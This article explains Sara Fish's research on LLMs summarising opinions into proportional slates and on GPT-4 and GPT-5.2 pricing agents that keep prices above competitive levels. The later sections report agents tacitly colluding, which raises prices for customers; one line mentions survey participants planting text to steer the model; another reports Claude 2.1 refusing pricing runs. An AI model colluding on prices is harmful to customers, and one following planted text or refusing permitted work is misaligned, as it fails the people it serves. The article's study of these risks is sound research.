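# Sara Fish on generative social choice and algorithmic collusion by language models

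## Sara Fish's work and the ideas behind it

Sara Fish is a doctoral student at Harvard University whose research combines economics and computer science. Most of her recent papers concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer written instructions, called prompts. In some, Fish and coauthors use LLMs to condense many people's opinions into a few statements, with a mathematical guarantee that no large group goes unrepresented. In others, they have LLMs make economic decisions, especially about prices, and measure the results.

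Fish took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Caltech and published papers in combinatorics in 2019 and 2020. She is now doing a PhD in applied mathematics, according to the Kempner Institute's page *Sara Fish*. The institute, a Harvard centre for AI research, and the US National Science Foundation both support her with graduate fellowships. Her adviser, Yannai Gonczarowski, belongs to Harvard's economics and computer science departments. In June 2026 her own page, *Sara Fish*, still listed her as a "fourth-year", so she should have started her fifth year that autumn.

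Her main papers on LLMs are these:

- Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, introduced the method for summarising opinions. They presented it at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) in 2024, and the *Journal of the ACM* published it in 2026. OpenAI gave the project $100,000 through a programme on democratic input to AI.
- Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, extended the theory. The International Conference on Machine Learning selected it in 2025 for an oral presentation, which put it in the top 1 per cent.
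- Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, let LLMs set prices for competing firms. It remains a preprint, with a first version from January 2024 and a revision from August 2026. A one-page abstract appeared at EC in 2026.
- *EconEvals*, by Fish, Julia Shephard, Minkai Li, Ran Shorrer and Gonczarowski, measures how LLMs make economic decisions. It has been available as a preprint since March 2025.

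Fish has also written about stable menus of public goods, a matching problem, in a paper at EC in 2025. Fish helped design one of the ranking algorithms tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a study of polarisation on social media, and contributed three questions to the AI benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

The papers on opinions and the papers on prices draw on separate bodies of theory, both older than LLMs.

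### Fair representation on a short list

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. One of its standard problems is the committee election, in which each voter approves any number of candidates and a voting rule fills *k* seats. If the candidates are statements, the committee is called a slate, which is a short list of statements that has to represent all the participants (the people who gave their opinions).

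Proportionality entitles a group to a share of the slate that matches its size. If a slate of *k* statements represents *n* participants, a group of *n/k* is large enough to deserve one statement. With 100 participants and five statements, that is 20 people. In 2017 Haris Aziz and coauthors proposed a minimum standard based on this idea, called justified representation. A slate violates it if at least *n/k* participants all approve the same statement but none of them approves any statement on the slate.

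That is too easy to satisfy. In the second version of their paper, Fish and colleagues give an example with three participants and a slate of three statements. Participants 1 and 2 both approve statements A and A′, and participant 3 approves B and B′. Since *n/k* is 3/3 = 1, each participant alone is a large enough group to deserve a statement. The slate {A, B, B′} passes because every participant approves something on it. But two thirds of the participants get only one statement they approve, while the remaining third gets two. The slate {A, A′, B} would be proportional.

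Researchers had already devised stricter conditions that rule out the lopsided slate. One of them, extended justified representation, considers how many statements on the slate a person approves. Participants 1 and 2 agree on two statements and are numerous enough to deserve two, so a slate that gives them only one fails. Fish and colleagues did not want to count this way because they treat each statement as a whole viewpoint. They hold that a person is well represented by one statement that fits closely, not by partial agreement with several. They argue that representing people through several statements would produce slates of "vague, inoffensive statements". Adapting the stricter conditions to count only a person's best statement would allow {A, B, B′} again.

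Their own condition is balanced justified representation (BJR). It starts by splitting the participants evenly among the statements on the slate, so that each statement speaks for the same number of people, give or take one. It then forbids ignoring any group that is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees on one. In symbols, let *N* be the participants, *W* the slate, *U* the universe of possible statements, and uᵢ(x) the rating that participant *i* would give statement *x*. The slate satisfies BJR if there is a matching ω from *N* to *W*, with each statement matched to ⌊n/k⌋ or ⌈n/k⌉ participants, for which no group *S*, statement *x* in *U* and threshold θ meet all of these conditions together:

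- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough;
- uᵢ(x) ≥ θ for every *i* in *S*, so everyone in the group rates *x* at θ or higher;
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every *i* in *S*, so everyone in the group has a statement they rate below θ.

We can test the slate {A, B, B′} again, counting approval as a rating of 1 and disapproval as 0. Each statement must go to exactly one person. Only one of participants 1 and 2 can have A, so the other must take B or B′, which that participant rates at 0. That participant alone is a large enough group, and would rate A′ at 1. With θ = 1, all the conditions hold however the statements are matched to people, so the slate fails. The slate {A, A′, B} passes because everyone can have a statement they approve.

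Any slate that satisfies BJR also satisfies plain justified representation. How much more BJR guarantees a group depends on the group's size. Suppose 40 out of 100 participants would all rate some statement at 4, and the slate has five places. BJR ensures that at most 19 of them end up with a statement they rate lower than 4, because any 20 who did would form a group with a valid complaint. If the like-minded group has exactly 20 members, BJR guarantees only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate at 4 or higher. A stricter rule would forbid any slate where a large group could switch to another statement that each member rates higher than their current one, without requiring a common threshold. Fish and colleagues show that in some cases no slate can satisfy this rule.

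BJR also compares the slate with every statement in *U*, including statements nobody has written yet. A voting rule can go through the fixed list of candidates in an ordinary election, but no such list exists for *U*. Fish and colleagues brought in LLMs to address this difficulty.

### Two firms and the temptation to undercut

The theory behind the pricing work concerns firms that meet repeatedly in the same market. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period both set a price at the same moment, customers respond, and each firm sees the other's price before the next period begins. Fish and colleagues took their version of this market from an earlier study of pricing software, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Demand follows what economists call a logit formula. With the currency unit set to one, firm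 *i* sells

qᵢ = β · exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a₁ − p₁)/μ) + exp((a₂ − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where pᵢ is the firm's price and aᵢ the quality of its product. The term with a₀ stands for buying nothing. The parameter μ captures how different the products are in customers' eyes: when it is small, a small price gap moves many customers. In the main experiments both qualities are 2, a₀ is 0, μ is 0.25 and each unit costs 1 to make. The scale β is 100, so one can read qᵢ as the number of customers out of a hundred who buy from firm *i*.

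Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. Under logit demand, a firm's best markup over cost is μ/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of customers it serves. When both firms charge about 1.47, each serves 47 per cent of customers. The best markup is then 0.25/0.53, or 0.47, so neither firm gains by changing its price. Each earns 22.29 per period.

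The monopoly price is the price that one owner of both firms would set to maximise their joint profit. Such an owner gains nothing by luring customers from one product to the other, so the best markup rises to μ/(1 − 2s), which gives a price of about 1.92 and a profit of 33.75 per firm. Customers who still buy pay about 0.45 more than at the Nash price, and the share who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%. Any price above the Nash price is called supracompetitive.

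If both firms are better off at 1.92, why would they not simply stay there? Because each can do better still at the other's expense, as the formula shows:

| Price of firm 1 | Price of firm 2 | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| 1.650 | 1.925 | 41.15 | 19.50 |

If firm 1 cuts its price to 1.65, it makes less on each sale but sells 63 units instead of 36. Firm 2, which has not changed its price, loses more than 40 per cent of its profit. In a single round firm 2 cannot respond, so a firm that expects to be undercut will not charge 1.92. If firm 2 can respond, its most profitable price is about 1.55. Firm 1's best response to that is about 1.51, and further undercutting brings both prices down towards 1.47.

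Repetition changes the calculation, because the prospect of that slide can itself keep a firm from starting it. Suppose each firm charges 1.92 for as long as the other does, and goes back to the Nash price for good after any cut. Undercutting then brings in about 7.4 extra, once, and costs about 11.5 in every later period. Write δ for the value a firm puts today on one unit of profit next period. Holding the price pays if

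33.75/(1 − δ) ≥ 41.15 + δ · 22.29/(1 − δ)

which works out at δ of about 0.39 or more. Calvano and colleagues give roughly the same threshold, 40 per cent. Few real firms are so impatient, at least if a period is a day or a week. Real punishments may be milder and shorter than this one, so long as they wipe out the gain from cheating.

The firms do not need to talk for this to work, but each must expect the other to retaliate, and the theory does not explain where that expectation comes from. Charging the Nash price forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. So the theory shows that independent firms can sustain supracompetitive prices, but not whether they or their software will end up doing so.

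### Software that learned to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues studied that question using Q-learning, a simple method for learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation and an action. In their market, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period and the action is the next price. With 15 permitted prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries, each an estimate of present and future profit. After every period, the program updates the entry it has just used, blending the old value with the profit it earned and the best value available in the new situation. It usually picks the price with the highest entry, but early on it often picks at random to gather information, and it does this less over time. It starts with no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

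Two such programs playing against each other learned to set prices above the Nash level. Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Average profits were between 0.70 and 0.90 across the learning settings they tried. A typical 0.85 would be about 32 per firm, using the profit figures above. Average profits on the scale fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

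High prices alone might mean only that the programs had learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserve the word collusion for prices held up by reward and punishment. To test for it, they took pairs of trained programs and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. The initial cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95 per cent of cases. They also trained programs to give little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), which in theory should not be able to collude, and the profit gain dropped to 0.16. These results are good evidence that retaliation sustained the high prices, and they made the study the standard example of autonomous algorithmic collusion. Fish and colleagues use that term more broadly, for supracompetitive prices reached by algorithms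 that nobody designed or told to reach them.

Fish and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a firm would use such a program, and the more obvious is the training. At the midpoint of the learning settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down. If a firm changed its price every five minutes, that would take about eight years, with a great many random prices along the way. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the end, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. Their own test of that idea had mixed results. When they paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still mean months at five minutes per period. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel are more critical in *Artificial Collusion*, a paper that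 first circulated in 2022. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive outcomes only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. The rivals must also all commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same starting moment, which looks to them more like an explicit cartel than an accident.

The other doubt is that rivals could exploit the program. Once trained, it follows a fixed rule, which a competitor can learn. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, built a competitor that does this. It tried out prices against a trained program of the Calvano type for at most 1,562 steps, recorded the replies, and then chose the most profitable sequence of prices. It earned 0.363 per period to the program's 0.229. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that their trained programs played so close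 to optimally that even a clever opponent could gain very little. But Rocher and colleagues used a somewhat different market, with 25 price steps and zero costs. A program's vulnerability probably depends on such details and on how thoroughly it has trained. Rocher and colleagues also found that the program's owner can restore lost profits by retraining it, at least until the next attack.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer turned to LLMs because an LLM comes already trained and copes with many settings it was not built for, so it does not need years of learning before it can be used. A rival might still be able to take advantage of it, and only an experiment can show whether that is so.

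## How generative social choice turns many opinions into a few statements

Balanced justified representation (BJR) covers even statements that nobody has written yet, so Fish and colleagues split the problem in two. They first assume a helper that answers two kinds of question perfectly, and prove that a procedure using its answers always produces a slate that satisfies BJR. Then they have an LLM answer the questions and measure how far its answers fall short of perfect. They call this approach generative social choice. The proof does not depend on any particular model, so researchers can switch to a better LLM without redoing it.

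### Two queries and one procedure

The questions are called queries. A discriminative query, DISC(i, x), asks how highly participant *i* would rate statement *x*. A generative query, GEN(S, r), asks for the statement that best satisfies *r* members of a group *S*. To compare statements, list the group's ratings of each one from highest to lowest and look at the *r*-th:

GEN(S, r) = the statement *x* in *U* with the largest *r*-th highest rating among the members of *S*

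If *r* is 20, a statement's score is the 20th-highest rating it receives, and lower ratings don't affect it.

The procedure, Process 1, fills a slate of *k* statements for *n* participants like this:

1. Ask for the statement that best satisfies *n/k* of the remaining participants (rounded up), and put it on the slate.
2. Use discriminative queries to find the *n/k* remaining participants who rate it highest. Match them to the statement and take them out of the pool.
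3. Repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

If *n/k* is not a whole number, some rounds remove one person more than others. Here is a case with four people, two places and only four possible statements:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Second-highest rating, round 1 | Second-highest rating, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
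| Z | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each statement has to represent two people, so the statement with the best second-highest rating wins each round. X wins the first round, and persons 1 and 2 leave. Y wins the second, and everyone ends up with a statement they rate at 4 or more. Z is a bland compromise that would win if one statement had to satisfy all four people, but in each round two of the remaining people agree on a statement they both rate higher. Average ratings would not separate X, Y and Z, which all average 3. Person 1 prefers V to X, but V appeals to nobody else, and one person in four is too small a group to be entitled to one of the two statements.

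The proof that Process 1 satisfies BJR is short. Suppose every member of a group large enough to deserve a statement would rate some statement *x* at θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which any member leaves the pool, the whole group is still there, so the query could return *x*, which has at least *n/k* supporters at θ. The statement it does return must do at least as well, so its top *n/k* supporters all rate it at θ or higher. Any group member who leaves in that round is one of those supporters. This satisfies BJR, which is violated only if every member of the group rates their assigned statement below θ.

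### When a query cannot take in everyone

The proof allows a generative query to cover all the participants at once. But an LLM can read only a limited amount of text, and each person's answers may take up hundreds of tokens (word fragments). Fish and colleagues therefore asked what happens if a query covers fewer people.

If each query covers too few people, no number of queries is enough to secure the guarantee. With 100 participants and five places, the guarantee fails if each query covers at most 16 people. For example, all 100 might approve one statement, while every set of 16 has another that only those 16 approve. A query about 16 people can correctly return their narrow statement, since they like it as much as the shared one. Five narrow statements reach at most 80 people, and the 20 left over are enough to deserve a statement.

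Larger queries can work in principle, but the number needed may grow exponentially with the number of participants. If each query covers an eighth of the participants, any procedure that always achieves BJR needs at least (2/k) · exp(n/12k) queries in the worst case. With six places, that minimum is only about one query for 96 participants, but about 9 × 10⁴² for 7,200.

These worst cases require a vast supply of statements that each please an arbitrary set of people and nobody else, and real opinions are unlikely to be so disorderly. Fish and colleagues measure this disorder with the VC dimension from learning theory. Here it is the size of the largest group in which, for every subset of the group, exactly the members of that subset rate some statement above some threshold. If this number is finite, a sampling version of the procedure achieves BJR with high probability. In each round, it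 draws a random sample of participants and asks for a statement that suits the members of the sample who do not yet have one. The sample size needed does not grow with the number of participants.

The sample can still be large, because its size grows with the fourth power of *k*. Suppose opinions vary along three dimensions and people rate a statement lower the further it lies from their own position, which gives a VC dimension of 4. With *k* = 5 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people per query, multiplied by a constant that Fish and colleagues don't specify. The theorem matters for a national consultation, but for a survey of a hundred people it is simpler to shorten everyone's answers until they fit, as Fish and colleagues did in their pilots.

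### How well GPT-4o answers the queries

The published tests of the queries use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and survey answers about abortion policy from 100 US residents. The participants described their views in their own words and rated how well each of five example statements captured them, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's written answers and four of the ratings, and asked it to predict the fifth. Across all 500 pairs of participant and statement, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points.

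Process 1 only compares ratings, so their order matters more than their exact values. GPT-4o correctly ordered 86.7 per cent of pairs with different true ratings, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It still ordered 83.3 per cent correctly when both ratings concerned the same statement, so it could not have relied only on which statements are popular. Most mistakes involved ratings only one step apart. But the five examples took distinct positions, and Process 1 often has to choose between similar candidates, which is probably harder.

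The generative query is harder to test because nobody knows the best possible statement. A single prompt worked badly. The LLM's output hardly changed with the number *r*, and its statements tended to be bland when they had to cover many people. It wrote well for people who already agreed but was poor at finding them, so Fish and colleagues used conventional software for the grouping. They had GPT-4o rate how much each participant agreed with 50 points taken from the survey answers, then used those ratings as coordinates to find participants who were close together. GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group, and the discriminative query picked the best candidate. Errors in the discriminative query can therefore affect both which statement wins and whom it represents.

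### Two pilots

The first pilot, funded by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme, took place in November 2023. It was about how far a chatbot should adapt its answers to what it knows about the user. Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents and used GPT-4 to produce five statements. They then asked 100 new people to rate the statements, and matched 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the best ratings. Of the 100 raters, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by their matched statement.

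Four of the five statements stressed privacy and the user's control over personal data, and the other asked that chatbots avoid false or misleading information. The repetition is appropriate because a proportional slate should give a widely shared concern several places. Of the seven people who felt less well represented, four did not trust companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, and three thought the benefits of using all the data outweighed the risks to privacy.

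In August 2024 Fish and colleagues ran another pilot on abortion, a subject that divides Americans far more. They used GPT-4o and the scale from 0 to 6 described above. This time 84 out of 100 people felt that their statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two levels of the scale.

Fish and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a slate from a single prompt, and this much simpler method did almost as well. Its mean rating was 5.15, against 5.31 for Process 1. Matching people to statements so as to maximise ratings raises the ratings of any slate, so this comparison is more informative than the 84 per cent figure. For every rating on the scale, at least as many people gave their statement that rating or higher under Process 1 as under the single-prompt baseline, but the average advantage is only 0.16 points.

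Fish and colleagues also checked the pilot directly for unfairness by looking for groups whose members all had a BJR-style complaint because a statement from the other slate would suit them better. Against the Process 1 slate, the largest such group had five members, who wanted a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. Against the baseline slate, it had nine. A violation requires a group of 20, so neither slate failed the check, though it covered only the few statements in the comparison. The results favour Process 1, but they do not show that a single good prompt would have left out a large group.

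Process 1, unlike the single prompt, is backed by a proof, but the proof assumes that the LLM answers perfectly. An LLM may be biased against some groups or viewpoints, and a participant could plant text in a survey answer to steer the model. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose a final vote. Participants would rate the slate alongside statements written by other participants, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a BJR violation. Otherwise they could run the process again, or choose a slate that satisfies BJR with respect to the statements people had voted on. Even if the model were thoroughly corrupted, the result would be no worse than that of an ordinary election among the participants' own proposals. The vote would mean more work for participants, and it can detect a missing viewpoint only if somebody has written it down.

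### A budget of words, and room for error

In 2025 Fish, Niclas Boehmer and Ariel Procaccia published a follow-up that changes both the slate and the assumption of perfect answers. Organisers now set a total number of words instead of a number of statements, and Fish and colleagues aim to give any x per cent of users control of about x per cent of those words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, even though everybody could find one they agree with. Under the new condition, statements for the majority view must take up nine tenths of the words.

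The revised procedure first looks for statements that people would rate at the top of the scale, then lowers the bar step by step. At each rating level, it tries various length limits and, for each one, looks for the statement that the most people would rate at or above that level. If the supporters' shares of the total word limit cover the statement's length, it goes on the slate and the people whose shares were used leave the pool.

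To allow for mistakes, Fish and colleagues describe an imperfect LLM with four numbers:

- β is the most by which a predicted rating can be wrong.
- γ is the share of the best possible number of supporters that a generated statement is sure to win.
- δ is how far below the requested level those supporters may rate it.
- μ covers the model's tendency to write less than the limit allows: its statement has to compete only with those that fit into a fraction μ of the permitted length.

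They prove that the slate then satisfies an approximate version of BJR with the error terms (2β + δ, 1/(γμ)). The first term is how far below the rating of a better statement everyone in a group may end up, and the second is how many times larger than normal a group must be for the guarantee to protect it. The error β counts twice because the procedure can underrate a good statement and then overrate the one it assigns.

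Suppose β = 1, δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.85, so that 2β + δ is 3 and 1/(γμ) is about 1.38. If 20 people would normally be enough to deserve a statement, the guarantee now starts at 28. If all 28 would rate the statement at 6 on a scale from 1 to 6, at least one of them must get a statement they rate at 3 or higher. If they would rate it at only 4, the guarantee has no effect, because every rating is at least 1. This is much weaker than BJR, but Fish and colleagues also prove that no procedure can improve on 2β + δ, and that 1/(γμ) is close to the best possible for long slates.

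The bound describes the worst case, and their simulations produced better results. Still, with errors of this size, the slates violated the exact condition in 45 of 100 simulated cases, compared with none when the answers were perfect.

Nobody knows what numbers to put into the bound for a real LLM. The 0.93 measured for GPT-4o is an average error, but β has to cover the largest one. Measuring γ would require knowing the best possible statement. The procedure runs without these numbers. The theorem shows that small errors do limited harm, but it cannot certify a particular slate without knowing how large the errors are.

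### PROSE on four sets of opinions

PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine) implements the new procedure with GPT-4o. It needs only a piece of text from each person, not the survey and example ratings used in the pilots. GPT-4o tends to favour short, generic statements, so PROSE has it score agreement and detail separately, and subtracts points for missing detail.

Fish and colleagues tried it on four sets of texts. Three consist of 80 patient reviews each, two sets about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug, with a limit of 160 words per slate. The fourth contains comments by 41 people on how to improve the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. They compared PROSE with a clustering method that writes one statement per cluster, with single prompts that did or did not include the opinions, and with a version of PROSE that writes five statements of any length.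 These are the mean scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, for how well people's statements represent them:

| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt, with the opinions | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
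| One prompt, without the opinions | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE scored higher in every comparison, by 6 to 40 per cent, and 14 of the 16 differences are statistically significant. Both exceptions concern the weight-loss drug, where a prompt that contained no reviews scored 3.15. PROSE also beat the version with five long statements, whose slates were two or three times the word limit. To check fairness, Fish and colleagues took 100 intermediate statements that PROSE had generated and counted how many exposed a violation. The share was between 5 and 19 per cent for PROSE's slates and between 13 and 68 per cent for the others. PROSE is therefore fairer by this measure, but its slates do not fully satisfy the condition.

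A serious weakness of the scores is that they came from GPT-4o, and none of the reviewers or residents ever saw the slates. Fish and colleagues used a different prompt for the scoring, in which the model reasons step by step, so that PROSE would not simply be grading its own slates. They also gave the single-prompt slates an advantage by using the final scores to match people to them. The same step would have raised PROSE's scores by about 15 per cent.

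They checked both prompts against real votes by 51 Bowling Green residents. In 84 per cent of cases, each prompt scored the comments a resident had voted for higher on average than those the resident had voted against. The sizes of those gaps were only weakly correlated between the prompts (0.13), which they take as evidence that the two are fairly independent. But both prompts were right for 39 residents, disagreed about eight and failed for the other four, whereas unrelated errors would produce only about one shared failure. The sample is small, but the overlap suggests that the prompts tend to fail for some of the same people, and only ratings from people could show how much this matters.

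The slates are also choppier than one would expect from their scores. The one for Bowling Green has 19 statements, six of them about traffic, and a slate on birth control ends with the single word "Disappointing." Fish and colleagues trace this to the procedure. Early on, a short statement can get very high ratings from a few people, who then leave the pool. By the time the required rating has fallen far enough for a fuller statement on the same theme to qualify, too few of its supporters remain.

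### One statement or several

Many related systems look for one text that everybody can accept. The best known is the Habermas Machine, presented in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). It uses an LLM to write candidate statements, chooses among them by voting, and revises the result after participants criticise it. This suits a group that needs a joint position, whereas a slate suits an organiser who wants to know the main positions, including those that contradict each other.

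In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) propose a later method that builds fairness into the process of writing a statement. They object that both the Habermas Machine and generative social choice treat the LLM as a black box. They point out that Fish and colleagues ask a model to maximise an objective and then assume that it has. This criticism applies more to the original theorem than to the follow-up, which drops that assumption.

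In Blair and Larson's method, an LLM prompted with a participant's opinion stands in for that person. At each step, the LLM estimates how likely the person would be to write each possible next token. The program searches for the text with the highest approval from whoever likes it least. In the example with four people, this rule would choose Z, the compromise that Process 1 leaves out. Blair and Larson report that their search improves the outcome for the worst-off participant compared with the Habermas Machine and other baselines.

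They also offer a lottery over statements and prove that no group could do better with its proportional share of the probability. To compute the lottery, the program has to list every text it might produce. When they tested this guarantee, simulated participants chose among three tokens at each of four steps, giving 81 possible texts. Each step of the calculation can be inspected, but the method still relies on an LLM to stand in for people. It assumes that the more likely a model prompted with a person's opinion is to write a text, the more that person will like it.

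## The experiment in which language models kept prices high

Fish and colleagues had two LLMs compete in the market described earlier, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each LLM set prices for one firm. A run lasted 300 periods, and in every period each LLM received one prompt and answered with a price.

### One period from an agent's side

The prompt starts with a few sentences, called the prompt prefix, instructing the agent to maximise the user's long-run profit. It then gives the cost of producing a unit and the most that any customer would pay, which is 2.34 times the monopoly price and so leaves plenty of room for overpricing. A record of up to 100 past periods follows, showing both firms' prices but only the agent's own sales and profit.

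An LLM retains no information between calls, so the agent keeps two short files, one for plans and one for insights. Each period, it reads both files, explains its reasoning, rewrites the files and sets a price.

The prompt leaves out the demand formula, so the agent has to work out from the record how customers respond to prices. The prompt also gives no indication that the rival is a machine, let alone the same model. The agents cannot exchange messages, and their instructions never mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. An LLM might react to the size of the numbers, so a third of the runs used the basic currency unit and the rest multiplied all costs and prices by 3.2 or 10. Prices below are in the basic unit.

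In an example from the paper, which uses a slightly different prefix, the agent opens at 1.50 and its rival at 3.75. By period 9 both charge 1.80 and earn 32.66 each, close to the monopoly profit of 33.75. The example also shows that what an agent writes is only a rough guide to what it does. In its insights file, the agent recommends staying 0.25 to 0.50 below the rival, but in the last three periods it had priced only 0.05 below the rival's previous price.

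### Five models without a rival

Fish and colleagues first tested whether each of five models could find the best price without a rival, because a model that cannot do so is unlikely to reveal much about competition. Each model had three runs of 300 periods as a monopolist. Only GPT-4 passed, reaching the monopoly price within 100 periods in all three runs and earning 99 per cent of the maximum profit in 96 per cent of the later periods.

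Claude Instant settled on a wrong price every time, and GPT-3.5 settled in only one run, also on a wrong price. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its runs, in one case because its advice "could potentially manipulate prices". Llama 2 never answered in the required format. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its files between periods, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues wiped both files.

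### Two prompts and two price levels

The main experiment used GPT-4 for both firms and compared two prompt prefixes, P1 and P2. Both include instructions to explore different pricing strategies. P1 adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allows "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and adds that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each prefix in December 2023 and January 2024, and averaged the results over the last 50 periods.

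Both prefixes led to supracompetitive prices and profits. Under P2, the average price was 1.69, nearly halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and the average profit was 28.6 per firm. Prices were higher under P1 (p < 0.00001), and profits came close to the monopoly level. In some P1 runs, the agents charged more than the monopoly price, which lowers both firms' profits.

P2 probably lowered prices by drawing agents' attention to undercutting, not by telling them something they didn't know. To check what agents already knew, Fish and colleagues asked new ones, before they had seen any market data, whether a firm that prices below its competitor typically sells more. Agents with either prefix said yes 20 times out of 20.

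The high prices also survived several changes to the experiment:

- **Random demand.** Small random shifts in demand made little difference, and P1 prices stayed above P2 prices.
- **Unequal firms.** When one firm had a better product, both still charged supracompetitive prices. The better firm charged and earned more, but with 12 runs per prefix the gap between P1 and P2 was only marginally significant.
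- **Mixed prompts.** When a P1 agent met a P2 agent, both priced above the Nash level. The P2 agent charged less and earned more.
- **Early profit.** A version of P2 that told agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later gave an average price of 1.685, against 1.689 for P2 itself.

Fish and colleagues also ran an auction in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner pays its own bid. In a single round, competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. Each agent made an average profit of 0.115 of the item's value when the prefix included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, but only 0.006 when the reminder was that higher bids win more often. Two perfectly coordinated bidders could earn at most about 0.5 each, so even the agents with the first prefix were far from a full cartel.

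All these experiments lasted 300 periods and used very simple markets. Fish and colleagues acknowledge both limits and leave other time horizons and more realistic markets to future research.

### The same test on GPT-5.2

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, at its "high" reasoning setting. They again did 21 runs of 300 periods. These are the results for the last 50 periods, with the distance from the Nash level to the monopoly level worked out from their figures:

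| | Nash | GPT-5.2 | Monopoly | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | 1.47 | 1.79 | 1.92 | 70% |
| Median price | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.92 | 55% |
| Mean profit per firm | 22.29 | 27.19 | 33.75 | 43% |
| Median profit per firm | 22.29 | 29.19 | 33.75 | 60% |

Fish and colleagues describe both price and profit as "about halfway" to monopoly. That is fair for the median price and roughly right for profit, but the mean price, 1.79, is about 70 per cent of the way, so customers paid much more than under competition. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would earn about 32.5 each, well above the actual mean of 27.19. In some runs, therefore, prices must have been too high, too low or too far apart to be very profitable.

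This replication shows that the high prices were not limited to GPT-4. It did not include P2, so it did not test whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4. Fish and colleagues also did not repeat their search for a cause on the newer model.

### Rewriting the agents' plans

In theory, firms keep prices high because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of this in the GPT-4 agents' plans, but only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mention a price war. Of these, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60 per cent of those come from P1 runs.

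To find out whether such sentences affect prices, they used a method they call implantation. They rewound a run to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence they chose, erased its insights, and asked it for a price again. They then compared this price with the agent's original one. One implanted sentence begins "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war" and goes on to mention lost profit.

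They did this with three sentences about price wars, for both agents in all 42 runs and in each of periods 2 to 13, which makes 3,024 observations. They also implanted four sentences about undercutting the competitor, which gave 4,032 observations:

| Implanted plan | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

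Fish and colleagues conclude that the agents kept prices high partly because of concern about price wars. They also argue that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, since the warning changed their prices less, and that P2 agents were already inclined to undercut.

The effects are small. A change of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. It is also a change in one price early in a run, so it does not show how much such plans contribute to the prices after 250 periods. The thousands of observations come from only 42 runs, so they provide less information than the same number of independent observations would.

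Fish and colleagues admit that erasing the insights also complicates the results, because the agent lost its notes when it got a new plan. But they erased the insights in both experiments, and prices moved in opposite directions. The missing notes could explain part of either effect on its own, but they cannot explain the difference of 0.077 between the two.

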